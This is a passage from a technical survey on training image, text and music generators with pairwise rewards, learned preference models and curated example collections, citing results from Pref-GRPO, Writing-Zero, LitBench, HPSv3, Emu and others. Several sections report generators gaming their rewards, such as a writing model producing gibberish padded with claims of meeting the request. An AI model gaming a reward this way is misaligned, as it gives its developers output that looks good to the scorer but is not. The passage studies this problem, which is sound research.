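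Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. The generator makes eight images for a prompt, and a separate model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair. An image that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 5/7, and GRPO proceeds as before. Wang and colleagues trained all versions on the same 5,000 prompts and tested them on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts. In this benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether an image shows what the prompt asked for.

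| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores added together | 61.8 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 |

Pref-GRPO improved most over UnifiedReward scores in rendering text (from 34.4 to 47.1) and logical reasoning (from 32.1 to 44.1). It also came first on three automatic measures of image quality that were not used in training. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the comparisons at random, the overall score fell only to 67.9.

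The fifth row of the table separates the effects of two changes. Turning the same evaluator's scores into win rates largely prevented the dark drift but added only 0.7 points. The other 5.1 points came from switching to an evaluator that compares images directly. That evaluator is a different model, so some of its advantage may come from other differences between the models.

Wang and colleagues attribute the stability partly to the wider spread of win rates, but this can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO rescales win rates too. Four images with win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have the same advantages as in the example above. A more likely reason is that ranking limits the advantage an image can get from an extreme score. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven near-equal rivals can get an advantage of 2.65. If the scores become win rates and there are no ties, the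 top image gets 1.53 however far ahead it is, so a trick that inflates the score raises the advantage less.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer comparisons. Its evaluator reads two texts, writes principles suited to the task and a critique, and gives each text a mark from 0 to 10. For each prompt, the algorithm picks one of the generator's texts at random as the reference and compares the others with it. A text that gets a higher mark than the reference earns +1, and any other text earns −1. The algorithm uses these rewards as the advantages without rescaling them. An unusually strong or weak reference would give nearly every text the same reward, so with groups of 16, the algorithm skips prompts where 13 or more texts have the same result.

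Jia and colleagues compared their method, Writing-Zero, with GRPO using an evaluator that scores one text at a time. Both started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no previous fine-tuning. A separate model trained on human preferences graded responses to 211 writing requests. The base model scored 1.23, the version trained on single scores 2.83, and Writing-Zero 3.84. The version trained on single scores had begun to produce gibberish, and it padded its answers with explanations of how well they met the request. These explanations averaged 417 in length, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero. That version still scored highest on WritingBench, a public benchmark, with 8.87 against Writing-Zero's 8.29, so a high WritingBench score doesn't guarantee readable text.

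The evaluator that scored single texts predicted the human choice in 64.7% of creative-writing pairs, against 57.5% for the pairwise evaluator, which had far less training data. The less accurate pairwise evaluator still produced the better generator, perhaps because that evaluator was harder to exploit. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

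Human judges saw a smaller difference when both methods started from a model that already had supervised fine-tuning. Over 166 requests, they preferred the pairwise version 28 times and the single-score version 18 times, and rated the rest equal. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. The judges preferred the pairwise version to the model before reinforcement learning by 47 to 13, which is much stronger evidence that the training itself helped.

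In UniCreative, published in April 2026, the generator writes six texts per prompt, and the evaluator compares each with another chosen at random from the group. The evaluator first writes criteria for the request, such as warmth and brevity for a wedding greeting, and then chooses a winner. A win adds 2 points and a loss subtracts 2. Wei and colleagues also subtract 5 if the model plans a short text in advance or fails to plan a long one, and up to 5 for unsuitable length. The planning rule outweighs the comparison, so without a length penalty, a winning text that breaks the rule gets −3 while a losing text that follows it gets −2. GRPO then rescales the total.

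On WritingBench, this training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, and a 1.7-billion-parameter one from 63.1 to 73.7. The same benchmark gave a high score to Jia and colleagues' gibberish. On short Chinese greetings, the share rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6% for the larger model. These results compare the trained models only with the same models before training, not with versions trained on single scores, so they don't establish that pairwise rewards caused the gains. Learning not to plan short texts may explain much of the gain on greetings.

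### Order, ties, cost and opponents

Model judges often favour an output because of its position. When Jia and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare texts, it gave the first one the higher mark about 60% of the time. Their evaluator initially favoured the second. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, once in each order. If two texts are equally good and the judge picks whichever comes first 60% of the time, each text wins 60% in one order and 40% in the other, or 50% overall. Developers can also accept a win only when the same text wins in both orders, and otherwise count a tie.

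Another approach removes the order bias from the evaluator itself. Jia and colleagues kept only training examples that Claude had judged correctly in both orders, and Wei and colleagues swapped the order of half their pairs during training. The vector model of Zhang and colleagues has no order effect, because it reads each output separately and reversing a pair only changes the sign of one output's lead over the other.

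The basic Bradley–Terry formula doesn't cover ties, so they need a separate rule. In Jia and colleagues' human test, 120 of the 166 comparisons with the single-score version were ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the pairwise version a win rate of 53%, or a lead of about 21 Elo points. Dropping the ties gives 61%, or about 77 points. If the judges had been required to pick a winner, most of their choices might have been close to guesses. Writing-Zero counts a tie as a loss during training, which can penalize both of two equally good texts, each when the other is the reference.

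The amount of computation depends on how many other outputs each output is compared with. Comparing every pair in a group of G takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for eight images and 120 for sixteen. Wang and colleagues measured 7 seconds of evaluation per training step for pairwise comparisons in groups of eight, compared with 3 seconds for single scores. In groups of sixteen, pairwise comparisons took 22 seconds and single scores took 5. Their request counts correspond to one comparison per pair, so judging each pair in both orders would double the number of requests.

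Comparing each output with a single opponent takes fewer comparisons (15 for sixteen texts in Writing-Zero and 6 for six texts in UniCreative), but the result then depends partly on which opponent is drawn. One time in five, the second-best of six texts will draw the best one and lose. This luck evens out over many prompts, because a text's chance of beating a random opponent from its group equals its win rate against the whole group.

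How informative a win rate is also depends on the opponent. Munos and colleagues trained one summarizer only to beat the model it started from, and it won 94% of the time according to a model judge. It won only 15% of the time against a summarizer trained with an ordinary learned reward. Another summarizer, trained against a blend of its current and original versions, beat the starting model 98% of the time and the ordinary-reward summarizer 60% of the time. The two win rates against the starting model were almost the same, although the second summarizer was far stronger.

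Jia and colleagues chose opponents from the same group because they improve along with the generator. They had considered using the best text from an earlier round as the reference, but the generator soon surpassed it. The drawback of same-group opponents is that the average win rate within a group is always 50%, whether the eight museum pages are all excellent or all terrible. The best of eight terrible pages still gets the top reward, and developers can't tell from the training rewards whether the pages are improving. To find out, they need to compare the new pages with a fixed set of old ones, and replace the set once the generator beats it nearly every time.

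## Preference models learned from human choices

Pref-GRPO compares every pair in a group of eight images for each prompt, so one pass through its 5,000 training prompts takes 140,000 comparisons. A person making 200 comparisons an hour would need 700 hours. A preference model trained on far fewer human choices can make these comparisons instead.

### From choices to a score

The choices can come from hired judges, from users of an image generator, or from votes that people cast for their own reasons. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses votes from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where members post short stories in reply to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Each pair consists of two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes is the winner.

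Raw vote counts can be misleading. Older stories, for example, have had more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the winner was posted after the loser. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvote totals differed by less than 25%. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

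The cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs, chosen without regard to posting time, levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test pairs. The same model trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction levelled off at 70% and usually picked the longer story. Both versions were less accurate than one trained on the much smaller clean set.

Developers can also screen the judges they hire. For *HPSv3*, a preference model for images, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) accepted only annotators who matched the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone who guessed would pass about once in 170 attempts. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and only pairs with very high agreement were used for training. The test screens out careless annotators, but also attentive ones whose taste differs from the artists', and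 the agreement requirement removes pairs on which people legitimately disagree.

Next, the developer takes a network already trained on large amounts of text or images. The last layer of a language model turns its internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual change of replacing that layer with a *scoring head*, which multiplies each number in the final representation by a weight and adds up the results to give one score. The head must learn its weights from the human choices, but the network beneath it already represents much of what matters in a text, such as tone and plot.

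Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r_w is the score of the output that people chose and r_l the score of the one they rejected. The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen output leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

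Each pair changes the scores in proportion to 1 − σ(r_w − r_l), which is 0.12 when the winner leads by 2, 0.5 when the scores are level and 0.88 when the winner trails by 2. Pairs that the model gets wrong therefore have the most effect on training. A pair on which somebody clicked the wrong button can look the same as a model error, and at a gap of 2 it changes the scores about seven times as much as a correctly labelled pair. Ma and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by having the model predict a mean and a spread for each image's score. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.8% on one test set and by less than a percentage point on three others.

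Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so scores for different prompts aren't comparable. A museum's page that scores 3 isn't necessarily worse than a bakery's page that scores 4.

The last step is to test the model on pairs held out of training. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output that people chose, and guessing would give 50%. Fein and colleagues trained on stories posted before 2023 and tested on later ones.

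### Scores and written reasons

A model with a scoring head, often called a *scalar* model, is fast but doesn't explain its scores. A *generative* preference model is a language model that reads both outputs and picks the better one, often after writing an analysis. A developer can read this analysis, although the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Wei and colleagues argue that an evaluator that writes criteria for each request fits the user's intention better and is harder to exploit.

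LitBench provides a fairly clean test of whether writing out reasons helps a model judge better, because Fein and colleagues trained scalar and generative models on the same pairs. Their best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 78% accuracy. A generative model that answered only "A" or "B" did about as well, but accuracy fell to 72% when the generative model learned to write reasons first. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. It dates from early 2025, so its gap with the trained models may not hold for current off-the-shelf models.

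*Beyond Correctness* (2025) seems to contradict this. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts. Annotators scored the texts for creative quality, and the researchers removed pairs with obvious errors or large differences in length. Four scalar models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while a model that wrote out its reasons before judging reached 81.8%. The paper suggests that subjective judgment may require intermediate reasoning.

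But 81.8% is the English score of a single model. The three preference models in the paper that reason average 64.6% over both languages. The other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, while the best scalar model reached 62.6% in English. Reasoning did not consistently help general language models used as judges. Claude 4 Opus scored 61.0% in English with extended thinking, and Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% without it. One of the four scalar models was built to grade mathematics, and its English results are identical to another model's in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

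The benchmark can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the ready-made models it compares differ in their base network and training data as well as in whether they reason. LitBench comes much closer to isolating it.

Still, reasoning may help under other conditions. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdicts matched the screenwriters' and stayed the same when the continuations swapped places, then trained their own model to imitate those analyses. Next they used reinforcement learning, giving the model +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of its reasoning. This stage used the remaining human-labelled pairs and further pairs on which several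 language models agreed.

On 500 new pairs, the largest version of the generative evaluator reached 63.1% accuracy after imitation and 68.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 54.1% for a scalar model of the same size. When the generative and scalar evaluators were each used to train a story generator in the same way, people preferred the stories from the generator trained with the generative evaluator 62.7% of the time.

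Two differences could explain why reasons helped here and hurt on LitBench. First, LitBench's model only imitated reasons written by GPT-4.1, which may have kept it close to GPT-4.1's own accuracy of 70.2% on the test pairs. Li and colleagues then corrected their model's reasoning against known answers. Second, LitBench supplied about ten times as many human-labelled pairs, which a scoring head needs to learn the readers' standard. With fewer pairs, a model that writes reasons may benefit more from what it has already learned about storytelling. Nobody has yet tested either explanation by varying one factor at a time.

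*StoryAlign* uses a harder test, in which a model must pick the best of four stories, so random guessing would score 25%. The best existing evaluator, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. Four of the eight ready-made scalar models scored below 25%, and the lowest scored 14.9%, which is too far below chance to be bad luck. Existing evaluators did especially badly when the best story was written by a human and the other three by language models. Training a generator on such scores would push it away from the human stories.

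The researchers then trained their own scalar model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. With the same data, the version based on Qwen3-8B reached 75.0% and the one based on Llama 3.1 8B only 61.4%. Few of the training pairs record a direct human choice. About 6,000 rely on readership figures from the Chinese site Douban. In another 30,000, the winner is a human story and the loser is a version that a language model altered, for example by changing the ending. In 10,000 more, the winner is a continuation by a model that had seen the human author's text. The researchers checked the assumptions behind these last two methods on only 20 samples each. A language model labelled most of the remaining pairs.

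StoryReward might therefore have learned partly to recognise human writing. It must have learned something else too, because it also did well when the same language model wrote every candidate story. Human annotators ranked 16 such stories for each of about 100 premises. In head-to-head comparisons with other preference models, StoryReward picked the lower-ranked story less than 30% of the time.

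| Test | Guessing | Best general model as judge | Scalar preference model | Preference model that writes reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 50% | 73% | 78% | 72% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | 50% | 69% | 47–63% | 57–82% |
| Li and colleagues, screenwriters' pairs | 50% | 62% | 54% | 68% |
| StoryAlign | 25% | 66% | 75% | – |

### Images

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes the differences between two of the best-known image preference models, ImageReward and PickScore, both from 2023. ImageReward learned from about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators, who judged whether a picture matched its prompt, was well rendered and was harmless. PickScore learned from about 500,000 choices by users of a public website. It builds on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

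HPSv3 followed in 2025, with 1.17 million comparisons. Its data include real photographs, which give the scale a higher top end than the image generators of the time could provide. It also replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that can read images. Ma and colleagues tested the models on each other's data:

| Preference model | ImageReward's test pairs | PickScore's test pairs | HPSv3's test pairs |
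|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 76.9% |

Most of HPSv3's lead on its own test pairs seems to depend on a network that is large enough to use the larger dataset. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP in the same way, it reached only 63.5% on these pairs, slightly less than PickScore. A Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters instead of 7 billion reached 66.3%.

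*HPSv3++* (June 2026) raised accuracy on the same pairs to 86.7%. The pictures in its new training data all come from one recent generator, Qwen-Image, so they resemble what an evaluator has to rank while a generator is being trained. Annotators judged each pair twice, once for how well the pictures followed the prompt and once for how they looked. On new test pairs, the model predicted 88.1% of the choices about prompt-following and 79.1% of those about looks, which fits the distinction between convergent and divergent criteria.

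These two figures are probably too high, because the researchers discarded every pair on which both the old HPSv3 and a vision-language model disagreed with the human annotator. This removed about a third of the prompt-following pairs and more than a quarter of the aesthetic ones. Some of the discarded annotations were surely mistakes, but others may have been sound choices that existing models can't predict, and leaving those out makes the test easier.

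Datasets continue to grow. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a preference model trained on about 5 million pairs of public votes.

### Music

An early attempt to do the same for music brought no improvement. Between November 2019 and January 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen used OpenAI's code for learning from preferences to train a small GPT-2 model that wrote folk tunes in a text notation. As he reports in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, he listened to about ten seconds of each tune in a pair and chose the better one. He made about 7,400 ratings over more than 40 hours. In a final blind test, he preferred the tuned model's music in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%.

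The preference model had not learned to penalize endless repetition, so the generator kept drifting towards tunes that repeated one note or a short phrase. Branwen suspected that he had too few ratings, since some of the original text experiments used 60,000. He also compared unrelated tunes, which can differ in hundreds of ways, so a single choice gives little information about what made one better. Two continuations of the same opening would have differed in fewer ways. Finally, a script had marked broken or repetitive tunes as losers, and these labels eventually outnumbered his own by more than two to one, so the model may have learned to detect faulty notation instead of good music.

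He also found that the borrowed code gave a score of −1 to any output without a full stop near the expected place, a rule meant to make English samples end neatly. His notation rarely uses full stops, so nearly every tune got −1 until he removed the rule.

A more recent model, Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics (2025), gives speech, music and other sounds four separate scores, for production quality, production complexity, how enjoyable the content is and how useful it would be as material for making audio. It learned from people's ratings on these scales, not from comparisons. Keeping the scores separate matters because higher complexity isn't always better. A solo piano piece should score lower on complexity than a dense orchestral track, and a developer who adds the four scores together would penalise it for that.

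### Predicting choices for unintended reasons

The highest possible held-out accuracy depends on how much people agree. If 70% of people prefer one page over the other in every pair, even a perfect model will correctly predict only 70% of individual choices. An accuracy of 78% could therefore be close to the maximum on one dataset and mediocre on another.

Averages can also hide poor results on particular kinds of work, but small samples can produce such results by chance. *Beyond Correctness* stresses how unstable its models were across genres, citing one that scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on role-playing. Nearly all the poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the poetry category apparently had about 11 pairs, of which this model got 2 right. Random guessing would get 2 or fewer right about 3% of the time, and with so many models and genres, we should expect a few such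 results.

A model can also do well on held-out pairs and poorly elsewhere. Fein and colleagues tested their best LitBench model on five other sets of writing preferences, mostly involving AI-written or edited text, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%. They then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts. For each prompt, people compared the stories that the preference model ranked highest and lowest. People chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, although these pairs should have been the easiest for the model to tell apart.

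One reason is that the model may rely on features that happened to go with popularity on Reddit. Fein and colleagues looked for such features with a separate, simpler model, which predicted 61.2% of the choices from 32 learned features. Some are plausible signs of good writing, such as attention to a character's inner thoughts. But the feature with the largest weight was sustained first-person narration, which counted against a story, perhaps because many weak stories on the forum are in the first person. A generator rewarded for avoiding first-person narration would lose a good way to tell a story.

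Held-out pairs can't reveal this kind of problem because they come from the same people as the training pairs. If readers share a habit, a model that copies it will predict their held-out choices more accurately. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, October 2026) traced one such habit from human judges into the models trained on their choices.

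The researchers first asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Comparing only the photographs let the researchers hold technical quality roughly constant. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both when asked about "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) and when asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

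To test preference models, Mannering and colleagues took 100 face images and used an editing network to change one of 40 attributes at a time, such as hair colour, age or attractiveness, producing 16,000 images. They then measured the correlation between each model's score and the strength of each edit. Attractiveness had the highest correlation of all 40 attributes for four of the five models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. Because the attractiveness edits might also have improved the images' technical quality, the researchers ran HPSv3 on real photographs, where the correlation was lower, at 0.35.

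The study used two other models, CLIP and the LAION aesthetics predictor, as controls. For CLIP, attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlations, so its correlation was at most 0.27. Several of the preference models started from CLIP, so they probably acquired the bias from people's choices. The LAION predictor also had no particular link to attractiveness. It is a weaker control because it learned from people's ratings of pictures, though not from comparisons.

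ImageReward was the exception among the preference models, with a correlation of 0.30. When each image had its own detailed caption instead of a generic one, this correlation disappeared, while the other models' correlations only tended to shrink. The instructions to annotators may explain the difference. PickScore's users were told to click the image they personally preferred, whereas ImageReward's annotators judged fidelity and agreement with the prompt. They also described and rated each picture before ranking it, which may have slowed them down and drawn their attention to its quality. The experiment with the two wordings supports this explanation, but ImageReward also uses a different network and different annotators, so the instructions may account for only part of the difference.

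Attractiveness is a legitimate clue if a developer wants to predict which portrait people will click on, but favoring it is an error if the score is supposed to measure how well a picture was made or how closely it follows the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked an image generator for an unattractive face and adjusted the picture to raise its HPSv2.1 score. The average attractiveness, which another model estimated on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

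They also found a simple correction, which estimates how attractive a face is and adjusts the score to account for it. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 with little change to the scores. But it requires a separate model to measure attractiveness, and somebody first has to suspect that attractiveness is the problem. A bias towards third-person stories would need its own detector and correction.

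## Reference collections as training examples

Preference models can pick up unwanted habits, such as the bias towards attractive faces, because they infer a standard from people's choices. A developer can instead collect work that already meets the standard and use supervised fine-tuning to make the generator imitate it, without scoring anything. For text, training reduces this loss:

L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log π(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

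Here xᵢ is a request, yᵢ the example that answers it, t the position of a token in the example, and π the probability the generator gives that token. For many image generators, training instead adds random noise to a picture from the collection, and the network learns to recover the picture from the noisy version and its caption.

In both cases, the mix of works in the collection replaces the weights in a score. Suppose that 700 of a museum's 1,000 example pages have dark backgrounds and that the requests don't mention colour. A generator that imitates these pages well will make about 70% of its pages dark. Whoever chose the examples therefore determined how strongly the generator favours dark backgrounds, even if nobody gave them an explicit weight.

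### Choosing the works

In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's image generator of the same name on 1.1 billion captioned images, then on a reference collection of only 2,000. To build the collection, they started with billions of images and used automatic filters to reduce them to 200,000. The filters removed offensive pictures and pictures covered in text, and also used an aesthetic score and the number of likes. Trained annotators then cut the set to 20,000, mainly by removing mediocre pictures, and specialists who understood photography picked the best 2,000.

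The specialists followed written guidelines on composition, lighting, colour and background. They also asked whether a picture told a compelling story and whether it was among the best they had seen of its subject. The guidelines included avoiding monochromatic images, so an excellent black-and-white portrait would probably have failed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are subjective and depend on culture, but they expect the method to work with other tastes.

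Emu's training used no score, but its first filters did, so the specialists never saw the pictures those filters rejected. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, tested what the LAION aesthetics predictor would remove. Developers often keep only images that score at least 6.5. In a collection of mostly modern art, 634 of 10,733 realist paintings reached that level, but none of the 4,968 abstract paintings and only one of 762 works by Picasso did. A generator trained on a collection filtered this way learns very little about abstract art, even if skilled people make the final selection.

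Krea, which makes image-generation tools, objects to such filtering because it wants its models to cover many styles. In *Krea 2 Technical Report* (June 2026), Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that an aesthetic scorer may reject a blurred picture even when the blur was deliberate. They also see a use for unattractive pictures with accurate captions, because a model that has learned what an unwanted effect looks like can later avoid it.

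They still use quality and aesthetic scores in the later, higher-resolution stages of pretraining (the first and largest part of training), but only to remove extremely poor images, never to show high-scoring images more often. They also remove images that captioning models consistently fail to describe and images that cause visible faults in the generator's output.

Other developers rely more on scores. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set of about 650,000 images, each of which had to reach minimum scores for qualities including aesthetics and composition. *Fine-T2I* (2026) warns that automatic scorers can behave unpredictably on professional photographs, but uses one to filter its real photographs.

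Krea also excludes AI-generated images from pretraining, using classifiers trained to find them. Lee and colleagues found that even a small proportion of these images biased the model's output. They explain that such images are easier to learn than real ones, which effectively limits how good the model can become. Their report gives no measurements of the effect. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), by contrast, describes adding a moderate amount of synthetic images during fine-tuning, for sharper details and better coverage of rare concepts. This may suit a developer who cares more about reliable layouts than about a wide range of styles.

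### Captions, duplicates and training

Pictures rarely come with a matching prompt, so the developer has to supply one. Meta's team captioned all 2,000 pictures by hand. Krea first extracts any text from the image, then gives it to a captioning model along with information such as camera settings. A cheaper language model rewrites the long caption at several lengths, because users' prompts are often short. If a caption leaves out the fog in a picture, the generator may learn to add fog that nobody asked for.

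Duplicates also change the specification, since a picture that appears ten times has ten times the influence. Krea removed them with *hashes*, short codes computed from each image that match when two images are identical or nearly identical. One standard hash ignored colour and wrongly matched different pictures, so the team used a more detailed version together with a colour hash. Later they grouped images by content and removed close matches within each group.

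Removing similar images can also remove rare subjects, such as one athlete in a large group of sports pictures. The team therefore searched its captions for about 5 million subjects from Wikipedia and prioritized images of the rare ones.

Fine-tuning on a small collection must stop early. Dai and colleagues trained Emu on 64 images per step for at most 15,000 steps, or up to 480 passes through the 2,000 pictures. They stopped while the loss was still falling, because with further training the model would have fit those pictures too closely and become worse at other subjects.

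On a standard set of prompts, people found the fine-tuned model's image more appealing 82.9% of the time and the original's 15.4%, and the rest were ties. They also chose the fine-tuned model's image more often as the better match to the prompt (36.7% against 21.0%), perhaps because of the handwritten captions.

Dai and colleagues then varied the size of the collection and compared images from each version of Emu with those from SDXL, a leading public model at the time. Without fine-tuning, Emu won 24.8% of comparisons. It won 60.3% after training on 100 pictures, 63.2% with 1,000 and 67.0% with 2,000. They argue that the original model could already make beautiful images, but not consistently, and that fine-tuning restricted it to the better part of what it could produce. This would explain why 100 examples had such a large effect. But the 100 were a random sample of the final 2,000, so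 choosing them still depended on the whole selection process.

In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of enlarging a collection by lowering its standard. They used an image generator's internal activity to rank about 300 million pictures and kept the top 3,350. Generators trained on these made more appealing images than generators trained on larger sets of about 7,000 or 19,000, which included lower-ranked pictures. Judges preferred images from the 3,350-picture versions over those from the 19,000-picture versions in 60% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the generator. Emu, by contrast, improved with more pictures of the same standard.

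Krea uses a small, hand-picked set near the end of training, after a broad collection has taught the model many subjects and styles. The team fine-tunes separate versions on highly aesthetic images from individual visual domains, then merges their weights into one model. Lee and colleagues report that this reduced the excessive saturation and texture problems of earlier versions. The merged model then goes through preference training and reinforcement learning.

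### Training on an author's complete works

The most detailed evidence for writing comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which was later expanded with more readers. They recruited 28 writers, almost all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each excerpt of up to 450 words, a writer received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen.

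In the prompted condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material. The researchers paired 150 human excerpts with 150 AI excerpts.

For the fine-tuned condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and split the books into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each passage. Each training example consisted of a request to write about that content in the author's style, followed by the real passage. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, leaving out the passage it would be tested on. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which they paired with each of three human versions, making 90 pairs.

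The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. They didn't know which excerpts came from AI. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt, and in another they chose the one closer in style to the author's original passage, which they could see. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

The study reports its results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one:

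OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

where p is the probability that a reader chooses the AI excerpt. A ratio of 1 means no preference. Because the formula squares the ordinary odds, the ratios can sound more dramatic than the choices behind them. A ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine.

| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | AI chosen |
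|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

(The percentages for the prompted condition follow from the formula.)

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions, but they only modestly preferred the quality of the AI text. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio measuring that quality preference runs from 1.16 to 3.02, or from about 52% to 63% of choices. General readers already preferred the quality of the prompted AI text.

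*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) reported majority verdicts from the same 28 experts and 131 general readers. When the AI was only prompted, the expert majority preferred the human excerpt on quality in 82.7% of pairs. After fine-tuning, the expert majority preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs. Majority verdicts can make a preference look stronger, because a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one.

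The readers' written reasons suggest that the two groups wanted different things. General readers often praised text that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images.

The human writers were also imitating another author's style, for $75 per excerpt, so the results don't show that readers prefer AI to Atwood or to these writers' own fiction. If a fine-tuned excerpt copied the original or left out required content, the researchers generated a new one. They then used GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned text. The excerpts were also too short to test whether a model can develop a plot.

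### Why the experts changed their preference

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning removed the features that made AI text recognisable, especially clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted excerpts that Pangram rated as more AI-like, but this relationship largely disappeared after fine-tuning.

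The researchers then estimated how much of the relationship clichés could explain. A language model listed possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers kept only those they both recognised. Cliché density explained 16.4% of the relationship before fine-tuning and 1.3% afterwards, a share too small to distinguish from zero.

This supports their account but leaves most of the reversal unexplained. Even with two other style features included, the explained share before fine-tuning was only about a quarter. The study also can't show whether the books helped because readers liked the particular author's voice or just because the chatbot's voice was gone. Asking a model trained on one author to imitate another would help distinguish these explanations. The two conditions also used different sets of authors, and only GPT-4o was fine-tuned.

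The number of books seems to have mattered little. The researchers had 22 books by Haruki Murakami but only two by Tony Tulathimutte, and across authors the amount of training text was almost unrelated to readers' preferences. As with Emu, fine-tuning may have worked mainly by redirecting abilities the model already had. Prompting the model with 20 passages and a description of the style did this much less well, but fine-tuning also used hundreds of times more text.

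### What imitation leaves unspecified

A generator copies what its examples have in common, including their faults. During pretraining, Krea's model tended to produce flat-coloured backgrounds and unwanted borders, so the team had to remove the images that contributed to them. Even a set of good pictures can have drawbacks. Fine-tuning on the Alchemist pictures made all five generators' images more detailed, but judges looking for defects preferred the fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only 41% of the time. Startsev and colleagues suspect that more complex scenes leave more room for mistakes.

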